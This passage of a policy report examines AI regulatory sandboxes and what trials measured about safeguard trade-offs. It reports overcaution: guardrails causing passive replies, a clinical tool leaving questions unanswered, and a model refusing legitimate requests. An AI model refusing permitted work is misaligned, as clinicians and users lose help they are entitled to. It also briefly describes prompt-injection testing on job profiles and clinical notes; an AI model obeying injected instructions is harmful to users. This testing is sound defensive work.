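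Buscemi and colleagues also want regulators to follow systems after they leave the sandbox, with compliance updates and repeated performance checks. The Act separately requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them once they are on the market. For the sign-reading company, that would mean checking whether vandals had started using stickers it hadn't tested in the trial.

### What participation changes in law

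A company in a sandbox gets the regulator's view of what the law requires while it can still change its product cheaply. Authorities also cannot fine it for breaching the AI Act if it keeps to the plan and the terms of participation and follows the regulator's guidance in good faith. This protection extends to other laws, such as data protection law, only if the authorities responsible for them took an active part in the supervision and gave guidance on compliance.

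The company remains liable for damage. If the software controlled a speed limit display during a trial, misread a sign and contributed to a crash, the injured driver could claim compensation under the same liability law as outside the sandbox. People affected by the trial also keep their fundamental rights, and the regulator keeps its power to step in.

The exit report can speed up the later conformity assessment. Market surveillance authorities (which police products on sale) and notified bodies (independent organisations that carry out some assessments) must take the report "positively into account". But the report does not create a legal presumption that the system complies. Ahern notes that companies can get that presumption by following harmonised standards (technical standards that the EU recognises for this purpose), so some may prefer that route.

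Researchers disagree about whether an AI Act sandbox can relax the rules. Buscemi and colleagues write that regulators may grant temporary exemptions, for example from documentation duties, while Ahern says the sandbox cannot relax legal rules. Article 57 supports Ahern's view. It requires regulators to use their discretion to support innovation, but only "within the limits of the relevant law", and gives them no power to suspend a requirement.

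Article 59 does make one thing easier, which is reusing personal data. Suppose the road authority has 200,000 street photographs that it took to plan repairs, and many show faces and number plates. Data protection law restricts their use for a new purpose such as training software. In a sandbox, the company may use them if several conditions hold:

- The project serves a substantial public interest in a listed area. Transport safety is on the list, as are public health and the environment.
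- The company needs the data to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and anonymised or synthetic data would not do the job.
- The data stay in a separate, protected environment that only authorised people can enter.
- The work leads to no decisions about the people in the data.
- The company deletes the data when its participation or the permitted storage period ends.

Whether the company meets the second condition depends on how much accuracy the software loses when faces and number plates in the training photographs are blurred to protect privacy. If software trained on the blurred photographs met the Act's requirements equally well, the company would have to use them. It should therefore train one version on the blurred photographs and one on the originals, and compare the two before relying on Article 59.

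A bank with a lending model would probably fail the first condition, because consumer credit is not on the list. But the bank may not need a sandbox if it only wants to check the model for bias. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, lets more companies process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This makes group fairness easier to measure, though strict safeguards still apply.

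### Testing without a sandbox

Companies can also test high-risk systems in real conditions without joining a sandbox. Article 60 requires that the authorities approve the testing plan and, generally, that participants give informed consent. It must also be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

| | In a sandbox | Outside one, under Article 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of testing | Depends on the project | Six months, with a possible six-month extension |
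| Fines under the AI Act | None if the company follows the plan and guidance in good faith | Possible |
| Liability for damage | Remains | Remains |
| Reuse of personal data | Possible under Article 59 | Ordinary data protection rules |
| Evidence at the end | The regulator's exit report | The company's own results |

The Omnibus made the second option available to more companies. Article 60 originally covered only the high-risk uses listed in an annex to the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring. It now also covers AI in products with their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. A new Article 60a lets each member state allow similar tests for another group of products, including cars and aircraft. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*, the new testing provisions have applied since 2 August 2026.

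A company that already understands the law may therefore have little reason to enter a sandbox. If many such companies stay out, regulators will learn mostly from inexperienced ones, whose safeguards may lose more accuracy or use more computing power than necessary.

### The EU's position in December 2026

The AI Act originally required every member state to have at least one sandbox running by 2 August 2026. The Omnibus moved the deadline to 2 August 2027. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. Member states can share a sandbox or join an existing one that gives them equivalent coverage.

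The new deadline leaves companies little time to prepare. Duties for hiring, credit and the other listed high-risk uses begin on 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. If a country opened its sandbox on the last permitted day, a company that applied at once might not get an answer until 2 November. It would then have one month before the duties began, but even the core route takes three months in Buscemi and colleagues' example.

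The Omnibus also allows but does not require the AI Office, the Commission's AI unit, to open an EU-wide sandbox. This sandbox would cover the systems that the AI Office supervises directly. With some exceptions, these are systems built on their developer's own general-purpose model, and AI within very large online platforms and search engines. A chatbot company that trains its own model could test its refusal training and classifiers there. Smaller companies would get priority, although few of them train general-purpose models.

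The European Commission still has to fill in the details through an *implementing act*, a set of binding rules required by Article 58. It invited comments on a draft until 13 January 2026, according to its *Regulatory Sandboxes* notice, and the EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2026), gave its views on 6 March. On 1 April, the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) reported that the Commission had not yet adopted the act. The Omnibus has since added the role of data protection authorities and coordination between countries to the subjects the act must cover.

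Article 58 requires the implementing act to guarantee the three-month limit, free access for small companies and EU-wide recognition of sandbox participation. Companies cannot count on these until the act applies. Ahern and the European Parliamentary Research Service both warn that, without common standards, EU-wide recognition would let a company choose the most lenient sandbox and use the results everywhere.

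On 9 September 2026, the Commission proposed a separate, non-binding Council recommendation on common principles for sandboxes that cover other technologies (Divissenko, *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, 2026). The Council, which represents the member states' governments, announced on 4 December that the governments had agreed on it (The Brussels Times, *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators*, 2026).

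Under the recommendation, governments should set clear conditions on eligibility, liability and confidentiality, and have procedures for stopping experiments that could cause harm. It also includes guidance on collecting and analysing the results. According to the announcement on Europalov, the Commission designed the proposal for areas without EU sandbox legislation, so it does not replace the AI Act's rules. Unlike Article 57, it allows for temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements.

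### Guidance, waivers and technical support

The AI Act's sandboxes mainly offer guidance within existing rules. Other programmes offer companies a waiver, which temporarily suspends or changes a rule, or technical support such as data and computing power. These differences affect what a regulator can learn.

Under the US SANDBOX Act, a bill that Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, a company could ask the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy to waive or modify a federal regulation that hindered its AI product. The company would have to describe the expected benefits, the risks and how it planned to reduce those risks. The agency responsible for the regulation would review the request, and the company could appeal to the White House office if the agency refused. A waiver would last two years, and renewals could extend it to ten. Each year, the office would recommend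 to Congress which regulations to amend or repeal.

Supporters of any bill that has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 would have to introduce it again. The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan also called for sandboxes, but ones run by individual regulators, such as those for medicines and financial markets.

Some states already offer relief from their own rules. Utah's 2024 AI law set up an office that can sign agreements with companies. An agreement may reduce fines or give the company time to correct a violation before any penalty. It lasts up to 12 months and can be extended once for the same length. A Texas law in force since January 2026 allows tests of up to 36 months. Neither state can waive federal law.

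Waivers can produce evidence that guidance alone cannot. Suppose the law required every sign-reading system in use to match D's level of protection. A company could still compare B and D in a laboratory, or run B alongside staff who made the decisions. But a regulator would have to waive the requirement to learn what happens when a road authority relies on B every day. People on those roads would then bear the added risk, so the regulator would need strong reasons to expect it to be small.

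The FCA combines all three approaches. In its original sandbox, companies can get individual guidance and limited permission to serve real customers, and the FCA can waive some of its own rules but not an Act of Parliament. Its Digital Sandbox provides datasets for early experiments. In 2025, it added the Supercharged Sandbox, which gives companies access to computing from the chipmaker Nvidia, and AI Live Testing, for companies ready to try a system on the market.

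Access to data and computing would help the sign-reading company most at the start, when it might not be able to afford the eleven-fold increase in training compute that adversarial training can require. With enough computing, it could train many configurations and perhaps find one that beats both B and D. The EU's sandboxes do not have to provide these resources themselves. Under Article 58, they direct companies, where relevant, to facilities such as the EU-funded testbeds. A small company may therefore have to deal with one organisation for legal advice and another for its measurements.

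## What have sandboxes shown about these trade-offs?

Sandboxes have shown that safeguards can make an AI system less useful, but have rarely measured how much. The clearest figures come from a British trial of a tool that answers doctors' questions. Testers found no false statements in its answers, but an early version left about one question in twelve unanswered. Most other published cases describe a trade-off in words or give figures only for a safeguard's benefit.

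### When guardrails make answers less useful

JobStreet, an online job site, uses a language model to explain to job seekers how well they match an advertised post and how they could stand out. In 2026, JobStreet's parent company, SEEK, tested the feature in Singapore's AI assurance sandbox with AIDX TECH, an AI testing company.

AIDX created profiles of fictional job seekers in three sectors, and SEEK paired them with real job advertisements. AIDX tested for false statements with 100 profiles and 900 reworded versions, checking each claim in the system's explanations against the profile. It tested for bias with about 5,000 profiles, including copies that differed only in a detail such as race, gender or the prestige of a university. It also hid harmful instructions in profiles using ten attack methods, and a second language model scored how far the system had followed them, from 1 to 5.

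The resulting case study, *Job Matching with Personalised Insights* (2026), concludes that overly strict guardrails make the system less helpful by causing it to fall back on neutral or passive replies. When a profile contained harmful text, the system often continued its task mechanically instead of steering away from the subject.

This finding is qualitative. The test plan did not vary the strength of the guardrails, so the tests could not measure how much more useful the explanations would have been with weaker guardrails, or how many more harmful replies would have got through.

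The case study is more precise about the resources that testing required. AIDX spent 40 working days and SEEK four, and both also paid for cloud computing. Creating the profiles and test sets took AIDX 18 days, and working out what inputs the system needed took another ten. The case study advises companies to save time and money by reusing test environments, prompt templates and synthetic profiles, and by concentrating on the most pressing risks.

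That advice is based on one assessment, which did not measure any saving. A second assessment would avoid 22 of the 44 days if it could reuse all the profiles, test sets and software. The real saving would probably be smaller, because the case study found that testers had to adapt their tests heavily to this system. The case study's lessons are meant for companies rather than lawmakers.

### False statements and unanswered questions

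The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs the AI Airlock, a sandbox for AI that counts as a medical device. Its pilot, from April 2024 to March 2025, included AutoMedica's SmartGuideline, a tool that answers clinicians' questions about diagnosis, drugs and treatment.

Language models can hallucinate, or make false statements that sound plausible, which in medicine could harm a patient. SmartGuideline reduces the risk by drawing its answers from official clinical guidance and following strict safety rules. These rules can also stop it from answering a question that the guidance covers, which for the doctor is much like a false refusal.

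Doctors put clinical questions to either SmartGuideline or OpenAI's GPT-4o without knowing which, and people checked the answers by hand. The table shows the results from the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Programme Report*.

| System | Answers with hallucinations | Questions left unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| SmartGuideline, early version | 0 of 413 (0%) | 35 of 413 (8.5%) |
| GPT-4o, compared with the early version | 6 of 80 (7.5%) | 0 of 80 (0%) |
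| SmartGuideline, later version | 0 of 436 (0%) | 5 of 436 (1.1%) |
| GPT-4o, compared with the later version | 23 of 436 (5.3%) | 3 of 436 (0.7%) |

The early version left many questions unanswered, partly because its safety rules made it handle slight changes in wording poorly. It also had access only to guidelines from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), while many questions were about drugs. Performance improved significantly once AutoMedica added drug data.

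Unanswered questions fell from 8.5% to 1.1% with no hallucinations in either test, so most of the early loss was avoidable. The early version resembles configuration C in the road-sign example, which lost accuracy because of its design. The later version left only slightly more questions unanswered than GPT-4o, and the difference was not statistically significant. The tool was still somewhat sensitive to wording. It answered a question about "signs that indicate need for referral" for venous leg ulcers, but not one about the "referral criteria" for the same disease.

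Finding no hallucinations in 436 answers is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.7%, by the 3/n rule. SmartGuideline differs from GPT-4o in its data and design as well as its safety rules, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the rules. The tests did not measure delay or computing use.

The pilot also turned the results into a risk score by multiplying the likelihood of an error by its severity. GPT-4o scored 9 (3 × 3) and the later version of SmartGuideline scored 2 (2 × 1). Unanswered questions received the lowest severity because they give a doctor no wrong information to act on.

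That is reasonable if the doctor then looks up the guideline, but less so if the doctor guesses or asks an ordinary chatbot. If a missing answer were as severe as a hallucination, the later version would score 6, still better than GPT-4o. But the early version would score at least 9, making it no safer than GPT-4o, because it failed to answer 8.5% of questions and the pilot gave even a 5% hallucination rate a likelihood of 3.

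The MHRA concludes in its report that measures that improve safety may make a tool less complete or less usable, and that anyone deciding whether to deploy the tool should weigh this trade-off explicitly. The report does not set a maximum rate for either kind of failure.

### Measuring only the benefit of a safeguard

The AI Airlock's second phase ran from April 2025 to spring 2026 and took seven products from 51 applications. One was TORTUS, which listens to consultations and drafts clinical notes for a doctor to check. TORTUS is registered in the lowest-risk class of medical device, on the basis that it only helps with documentation. An invented statement about a diagnosis or a drug could influence treatment, which goes beyond documentation.

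TORTUS AI, the product's developer, tested two safeguards. The "Shell" compares each part of a draft note with the transcript and removes or rewrites anything unsupported. The "Context Guardrail" screens text that doctors type in, to catch instructions such as a request for a treatment plan.

The company ran every combination of the two safeguards on simulated and real consultations, keeping everything else the same between runs. For the real consultations, it built a system that reprocesses each one under different settings without storing the patient's data or changing the note the doctor receives.

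The table gives results from the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026). A note counts as out of scope if it contains at least one unsupported statement that could affect a clinical decision. For example, one simulated note stated that a patient had no known exposure to asbestos, although nothing in the consultation supported this. A doctor who relied on the note might not consider an occupational lung disease.

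| Safeguards on | Out-of-scope notes, simulated | Out-of-scope notes, real | Unsupported text, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 56% | 39% | 3.0% |
| Context Guardrail | 42% | 30% | 2.9% |
| Shell | 13% | 17% | 1.0% |
| Both | 10% | 20% | 1.1% |

The Shell worked in both settings. In real consultations, it cut the share of unsupported text by about two thirds. The Context Guardrail helped in the simulations, where the testers added a prompt to every consultation to try to change the system's behaviour. But it had no statistically significant effect on the share of unsupported or out-of-scope text in real notes. Doctors typed extra text in only 15% of real consultations and rarely tried to misuse the system.

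With both safeguards on, real notes were no better than with the Shell alone. A company that looked only at the simulations could therefore overestimate how much the guardrail helps in everyday use. The guardrail may still be worth having against rare, deliberate misuse.

TORTUS AI measured how much unsupported text the Shell removed from the notes, but not how much correct text it removed by mistake. It used precision, the share of a note's text that is supported by the transcript or the doctor's own text. Suppose a draft contains 100 statements, three of them invented. A safeguard that deleted those three and ten true ones would raise precision from 97% to 100%, even though the note would lose ten facts about the patient.

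The company considered including omissions but dropped them to keep the analysis manageable. Its product already calculates recall, which falls when a note leaves out relevant content, so reporting both figures would have taken little extra work. The study also didn't measure how much longer doctors wait for a note when the Shell is on.

Another weakness is that a language model decided which unsupported statements could affect care. A separate test in the Airlock's pilot gives reason for caution about using models this way. Two radiologists reviewed a language model's verdicts on 70 summaries of radiology reports. They agreed with the model on accuracy in 105 of 140 judgements (75%) and on completeness in 91 (65%). The model also gave higher scores to summaries that recommended further action, even when the recommendation was inappropriate.

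### Explainability, readability and the right comparison

Some medical products in the Airlock involved trade-offs other than safety against usefulness. One was OncoFlow, a pilot product that prepares information for meetings about cancer treatment. Its developers set out to test whether simpler models are easier to explain but less accurate. They compared hand-written rules with language models, using 9,000 pathology reports and 3,000 radiology reports from an NHS trust in London.

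The rules performed poorly. They could pick out dates and numbers but could not connect a tumour's characteristics with other findings. The final version, which used a language model, extracted clinical information with up to 90% accuracy. Another part of the system found the relevant treatment guidelines with 92% accuracy and quoted the sections it relied on, which made its suggestions easier to trace.

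The developers measured each model's accuracy but did not give each one a comparable score for explainability. Instead, they surveyed 16 clinicians, three quarters of whom rated understanding the system's reasoning as extremely important. The survey shows that these clinicians want explanations, but it does not measure how much accuracy an explainable system loses. The results suggest that the rules were a poor alternative anyway, because they could not perform the task. The developers had also planned to measure processor use, but the results include no figures for it.

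In the second phase, NHS England's Safe Summarisation tool revealed an unexpected trade-off. The tool turns a patient's hospital notes into a short summary for a clinician to check. Its developers replaced the underlying model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, and compared the two models' summaries of the same synthetic notes.

The new summaries were more complete and more concise, but less readable. For example, instructions were "precise but packed together", according to an automated judge. Leaving out an allergy can endanger a patient, but a busy doctor may also miss one in a dense paragraph. The test didn't show which version led to fewer mistakes by clinicians.

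This result also exposed a problem with the developers' test for an acceptable update, under which no measure should become significantly worse. The new model failed on a strict reading of the test, but so would every move along a Pareto frontier, including one that gives up a little readability to prevent a dangerous omission.

The change of model could also affect false refusals. NHS England judged that the older model refused legitimate requests more often, and recommended extra tests on notes that mention overdoses or self-harm. A model with a safeguard designed for a public chatbot could decline to process such passages and leave vital facts out of a hospital summary.

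Two pathology products showed how much the choice of measure matters. PANProfiler Colorectal looks for a genetic feature of bowel cancer in images of tissue. In 791 cases, it detected the feature in 97.86% of the patients who had it and correctly ruled it out in 93.82% of those who did not. Its developers also proposed reporting the share of cases in which the software gives a definite answer. Software can look very accurate if it gives no answer in difficult cases, but the laboratory then has to test those cases, and this measure would show how many there are.

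The other product, Octopath, reportedly found 32% more dividing cells than pathologists did, and chemical staining suggested that many of the extra detections were real. A test that used the pathologists' counts as the reference would score even the real ones as errors. The developers presented these figures as an illustration in a workshop, so they are weaker evidence than results from a completed trial.

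### From test results to guidance

In the second phase, the MHRA helped shape the questions but left the testing and analysis to the companies. *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) gives the MHRA's own conclusions, including that developers should plan from the outset to monitor a product in use, because controlled tests do not fully reproduce real conditions. The contrast between simulated and real consultations in the TORTUS case supports this.

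The report also warns that people may check a system less carefully as it becomes more reliable, which could cancel out the benefit of a safeguard. Suppose unsupported statements make up 3% of a draft note and doctors catch 80% of them. About 0.6% of the final note is then unsupported. If a safeguard reduces the original share to 1.1%, but doctors come to trust the notes and catch only 40%, about 0.66% remains. These catch rates are hypothetical. The report suggests tracking how long doctors spend reviewing a note and how much they change, which could give a rough indication of the real rates.

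Some experts advising the MHRA thought that automated transcription should be more than 99% accurate, but clinicians replied that they could not guarantee this in their own transcription. The report concludes that regulators should compare AI with current practice and consider how serious its errors are as well as how many it makes.

It recommends updating the MHRA's guidance on a product's intended purpose and adding guidance on plans for future changes. Under such a plan, a company and an independent assessor agree in advance which updates the company may make without another full assessment. The UK government published draft regulations that provide for these plans while the MHRA was still reporting its results, so it is unclear how much the sandbox influenced the draft.

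The new provisions do not apply to the lowest-risk class of device. TORTUS is in that class, and NHS England intends to register Safe Summarisation in it too. The provisions would therefore not cover the two products whose second-phase tests of safeguards and updates are most relevant.

On 23 November 2026, the MHRA and NICE launched another sandbox, for AI used in mental health. The announcement, MHRA's *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026), invites applications and cites research in which 37% of adults had used a chatbot to support their mental health or wellbeing. The sandbox has no results yet, but it would be a good place to measure false refusals, because a chatbot that ends every conversation about suicide may avoid giving harmful advice but also leave people who need help without it.

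### Privacy and the data needed for testing

Germany's pilot shows that a lack of lawful test data can prevent measurement. In May 2025, the Bundesnetzagentur (the federal network regulator), the federal data protection commissioner and the Hessian digital ministry began a seven-month simulation of an AI Act sandbox. Two medical device makers took part. Both products were at an early stage and neither company had test data it could lawfully use, so nobody ran technical tests, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Pilot Project*.

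The lessons are therefore legal and organisational. Much of the work concerned overlaps between the AI Act, medical device law and data protection law. The report advises authorities to check that suitable data exist before accepting a project, and to choose companies whose legal questions matter to others in the market. This advice is useful for running a sandbox, but it provides no evidence about accuracy or computing.

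A sandbox under the AI Act could sometimes solve the data problem through Article 59, which allows some reuse of personal data. South Korea has similarly used its own sandbox to let companies train self-driving systems on unblurred video. Companies that film people in public must normally pseudonymise the footage before training AI on it, for example by pixelating faces. This protects passers-by but could remove information a vehicle needs, such as which way a pedestrian is looking.

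The Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), South Korea's data protection regulator, acknowledges that these restrictions can make it hard to develop AI models. By July 2024, the sandbox had allowed four companies, including Kakao Mobility and Woowa Brothers, to use original footage, according to Asia Business Daily. The newspaper's *To Use Videos Filmed by Autonomous Vehicles and Robots for AI* reports that, under a guide from that October, companies could use original footage only if the research required it and they followed all the regulator's safety measures.

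The government has since said that original footage can improve recognition accuracy by up to 25%, according to Asia Business Daily's November 2025 report on its plans, *Government Announces Measures to Enhance Competitiveness of Autonomous Vehicle Industry*. The article does not explain whether this is a relative increase of 25% or a gain of 25 percentage points. If a system recognised 60% of pedestrians after training on blurred video, a relative increase would raise that to 75%, while a percentage-point gain would raise it to 85%. "Up to" also suggests that the figure is the best result rather than a typical one.

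As with the road authority's street photographs, a convincing test would compare models trained on blurred and original footage. It would report accuracy for the objects that matter most, such as pedestrians at night, because blurring faces probably has little effect on how well a car recognises a lorry. It would also measure the privacy lost, for example by how often an attacker could identify a passer-by from the stored footage or the trained model.

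Despite the uncertain figure, the government plans to amend the Personal Information Protection Act and the Autonomous Vehicles Act to allow the use of unblurred footage. It also wants to collect video from private cars with their owners' consent, since the country had only about 132 autonomous vehicles available for trials and research. If both changes happen together, a later rise in accuracy could come from the larger dataset rather than the unblurred faces. Collecting more blurred video might recover some of the lost accuracy without weakening privacy.

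The sandbox has continued in the meantime. In January 2026, the data regulator announced that companies would be able to choose for themselves where they needed original footage, Asia Business Daily reported. In May, a review committee let the robot maker Neubility train its delivery robots on unaltered video (Asia Business Daily, *Delivery Robots to Train With Unaltered Footage, Boosting Autonomous Driving Safety*).

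### How often did sandboxes measure a trade-off?

The table compares the main cases. "Cost" includes any loss of usefulness, accuracy or readability.

| Measure or change | Cost observed | Quality of evidence | Consequence for rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails on JobStreet's job-match explanations | Less helpful, more passive replies | Low: described in words | None reported |
| Safety rules and official sources in SmartGuideline | Unanswered questions: 8.5% in the early version, 1.1% in the later one | Fairly good: blinded comparison, but several features differed | None directly; MHRA advises weighing such losses explicitly |
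| Checks on TORTUS's clinical notes | Not measured | Good on unsupported text, none on omissions | MHRA recommends clearer guidance on intended purpose |
| Explainability in OncoFlow | Not measured; the simpler system performed poorly | Low: no comparable score for explainability | None directly |
| New model in Safe Summarisation | Lower readability, alongside greater completeness | Moderate: same notes, but synthetic data and an automated judge | MHRA recommends guidance on planned changes |
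| German medical device pilot | Not measured | None: no technical tests | Advice on running sandboxes |
| Blurring video in South Korea | Accuracy said to be up to 25% better without it | Low: no published comparison | Government plans to amend two laws |

Of these seven cases, only SmartGuideline reports both how much harm the safer system avoided and how often it failed to help. None reports how much computing or delay a safeguard added. The Safe Summarisation study explicitly left delay and running costs to other parts of its monitoring. Developers' own measurements are a better source than these sandboxes on the inference overhead of a safeguard.

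This is partly because sandboxes are mainly meant to answer legal questions. Four of the seven products in the Airlock's second phase were discussed only in simulation workshops, where experts talked through scenarios. According to the German report, AI Act sandboxes are not primarily for checking whether a product works. Companies also have little reason to volunteer figures suggesting that their safeguards greatly reduce accuracy or need much more computing, and a regulator that lets them design and run the tests may never see those figures.

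Stronger evidence did not lead to greater legal change. South Korea's single, unexplained figure accompanied the most ambitious plans for changing the law, while SmartGuideline's more careful comparison led to general advice. Lawmakers may have other good reasons to allow original video, including the companies' experience of using it under supervision. But without a measured comparison, they cannot tell how much accuracy the public gets in return for less privacy.

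## How can test results be turned into requirements that fit the risk?

Test results can show that one version of a system finds more emergencies, treats groups more equally or needs less computing than another, but someone must still decide which version is good enough. EU law leaves much of that decision to the company that sells the system, and describes the limits in words rather than numbers. A regulator can make these decisions more consistent by setting a few minimum protections, then comparing harm and cost among the versions that meet them.

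### What the AI Act leaves open

The AI Act's *Article 15*, as published by the European Commission, requires high-risk systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". The Act gives no figures, but it requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. Under *Recital 74*, part of the Act's explanatory text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the appropriate level depends on the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art.

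In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) identify shortcomings in these rules and hope to help the people who write standards and benchmarks. As the road-sign example showed, a required level of robustness has little meaning unless the requirement specifies the attack.

The rules on risk management are similarly open. The European Commission's *Article 9* requires measures that strike "an appropriate balance" between the Act's requirements and leave a residual risk that "is judged to be acceptable". It also requires companies to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they define beforehand. A company therefore sets its own pass mark, although an assessor or regulator may later reject it.

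The Act is also unclear about how much cost matters. Article 9, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, requires companies to design out risks "in as far as technically feasible", which, read alone, could require a very expensive safeguard that prevents almost no harm. But the article covers only risks that a developer can reasonably reduce, and its reference to an "appropriate balance" gives a company some room to argue that a measure is excessive.

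*Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* called the Commission's original approach, which covered "any" residual risk, unworkable, and supported amendments to add reasonableness and cost–benefit considerations. The Act's final text refers to the "relevant" residual risk but does not mention cost. *Risk Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes interpreting this text using the safety regulation principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). In British safety law, this means reducing a risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth.

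Technical standards will fill only part of the gap. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). By October 2026 they had finished one standard for high-risk systems, EN 18286. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that the standard covers quality management, meaning how a company organises and documents its work. It became applicable on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

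CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), still a draft, is the standard that most directly addresses how much safety is enough. It requires companies to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". It does put safeguards in order, which VDE, a German technical association, lists as safe design, then protective measures, then information and training for users. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the company may not sell the system.

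These committees shape what companies must prove, so it matters who can follow their work. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the Commission was asked on 27 November to make that work more open.

The Act does not cap energy use or computing. Article 40 requires the Commission to request standards on reporting and documentation that could help high-risk systems use less energy, and on energy-efficient development of general-purpose models. Developers of general-purpose models must document their models' known or estimated energy consumption. The technical file for a high-risk system must describe the computing resources used to develop, train and test it. A company can meet these documentation duties by reporting only total energy or computing use, without showing how much of that total is due to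 a safeguard.

### Sensitive data for measuring bias

A limit on error gaps between groups has little effect if companies cannot lawfully collect the data needed to check it. European data protection law gives extra protection to information such as ethnicity and health. The AI Act originally let only providers of high-risk systems use such data to find and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the text of the Digital Omnibus, moves this permission to a new Article 4a and extends it to organisations that use high-risk systems and to developers and users of other AI, without requiring them to look for bias.

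National Law Review reports that the EU's data protection bodies advised in January 2026 that such use should still be allowed only when strictly necessary, and the final law keeps that test. A company must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work, and record why. It must limit reuse, pseudonymise the data and control access. No other party may receive or see the data, and the company must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

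Two of these conditions complicate testing. A company probably cannot rely on Article 4a to send patient records labelled by ethnicity to an outside testbed, but it could run the testbed's software on its own computers and share only the scores. And because it must delete the data after correcting the bias, it may need fresh data to check whether a later update brings the bias back.

### American and British guidance

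NIST released the first version of its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework acknowledges that desirable qualities can conflict. For example, privacy techniques can reduce accuracy when data are sparse. But it leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to tolerate, subject to applicable law, and advises stopping development or use when the risk is unacceptable.

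Under the ICO's guidance, organisations should identify trade-offs, assess how they affect people, look for technical ways to reduce them, and record who approved the final choice and why. The guidance is based on binding data protection law, so an organisation that cannot justify its use of personal data as necessary and proportionate may be breaking that law. A British company may therefore have to justify its choice to a regulator, whereas an American company that follows the NIST framework mainly has to satisfy itself. Neither document specifies how much accuracy a company should give up for a given gain in fairness or privacy.

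### A method for choosing the level

A regulator, or a company that expects questions from one, could work through five steps:

1. Define the harm and who suffers it. "A patient with a heart attack waits too long" is more useful than "low accuracy".
2. Test the safeguard at several strengths, including at least one stronger than the company proposes. A company could otherwise make its preferred version look best by never testing a better one.
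3. Discard any version that another matches or beats on every measure, as B beat C in the road-sign example.
4. Discard any version that fails a minimum protection, or *floor*, however much money it would save.
5. Of the versions that remain, choose the one with the lowest expected harm plus cost.

In symbols, the last step means choosing the configuration c with the smallest total T(c):

T(c) = Σₕ [nₕ × pₕ(c) × sₕ] + K(c), where gⱼ(c) ≥ fⱼ for every floor j.

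- h is a kind of harm, and Σₕ adds up all the kinds. A false refusal can be one of them.
- nₕ is the number of people each year who could suffer harm h.
- pₕ(c) is the probability that one of them suffers it under configuration c.
- sₕ is the severity of one case, in money or another common unit.
- K(c) is the yearly cost of running c, including computing and staff time.
- gⱼ(c) is how well c scores on protection j, and fⱼ is the lowest score allowed.

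A testbed can estimate pₕ(c) and much of K(c), and a trial in real conditions can help estimate nₕ. Measurement alone cannot determine the severities or the floors. These are judgements about what matters, so a public body should make them openly.

### One triage tool, two uses

Suppose a company makes software that reads patients' descriptions of their symptoms and flags urgent cases. Its *sensitivity* is the share of urgent cases it flags. The software has three configurations, which all raise the same number of false alarms. A is the basic version, B adjusts A to make its sensitivity more equal for men and women, and C combines several larger models. All figures in this example are hypothetical.

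| Configuration | Sensitivity, men | Sensitivity, women | Overall | Gap (points) | Computing per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96% | 88% | 92% | 8 | £0.02 |
| B | 92.5% | 89.5% | 91% | 3 | £0.03 |
| C | 96% | 94% | 95% | 2 | £0.50 |

Each configuration is worse than each of the others on sensitivity, gap or computing, so step 3 removes none of them. The regulator's minimum requirement is a gap of no more than five points, which rules out A.

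One customer uses the tool to book appointments. If it misses an urgent case, the patient waits a few days longer. Another customer uses it in emergency care, where a missed case may be a heart attack. The Act lists emergency triage, but not appointment booking, as a high-risk use. Booking software could still be high-risk as a medical device, in which case the duties would start on 2 August 2028.

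Suppose each service sees 100,000 patients a year, half of them women, and 5,000 of each sex are urgent cases. The regulator values the average harm from a missed case at £20 for booking and £5,000 for emergency care.

| Configuration | Missed cases | Computing | Total, booking | Total, emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (fails the floor) | 800 | £2,000 | £18,000 | £4,002,000 |
| B | 900 | £3,000 | £21,000 | £4,503,000 |
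| C | 500 | £50,000 | £60,000 | £2,550,000 |

B is the best permitted choice for booking, and C is the best for emergency care. C prevents 400 more missed cases than B and costs £47,000 more in computing, so it is worthwhile if a missed case does more than about £118 of harm. A missed heart attack clearly does more harm than that, so the regulator does not need to put an exact value on it.

The ALARP principle could change the answer for booking, where C would cost £47,000 and prevent £8,000 of harm. That cost is almost six times the harm prevented. A regulator who considered a cost of up to ten times the harm proportionate would require C for both uses.

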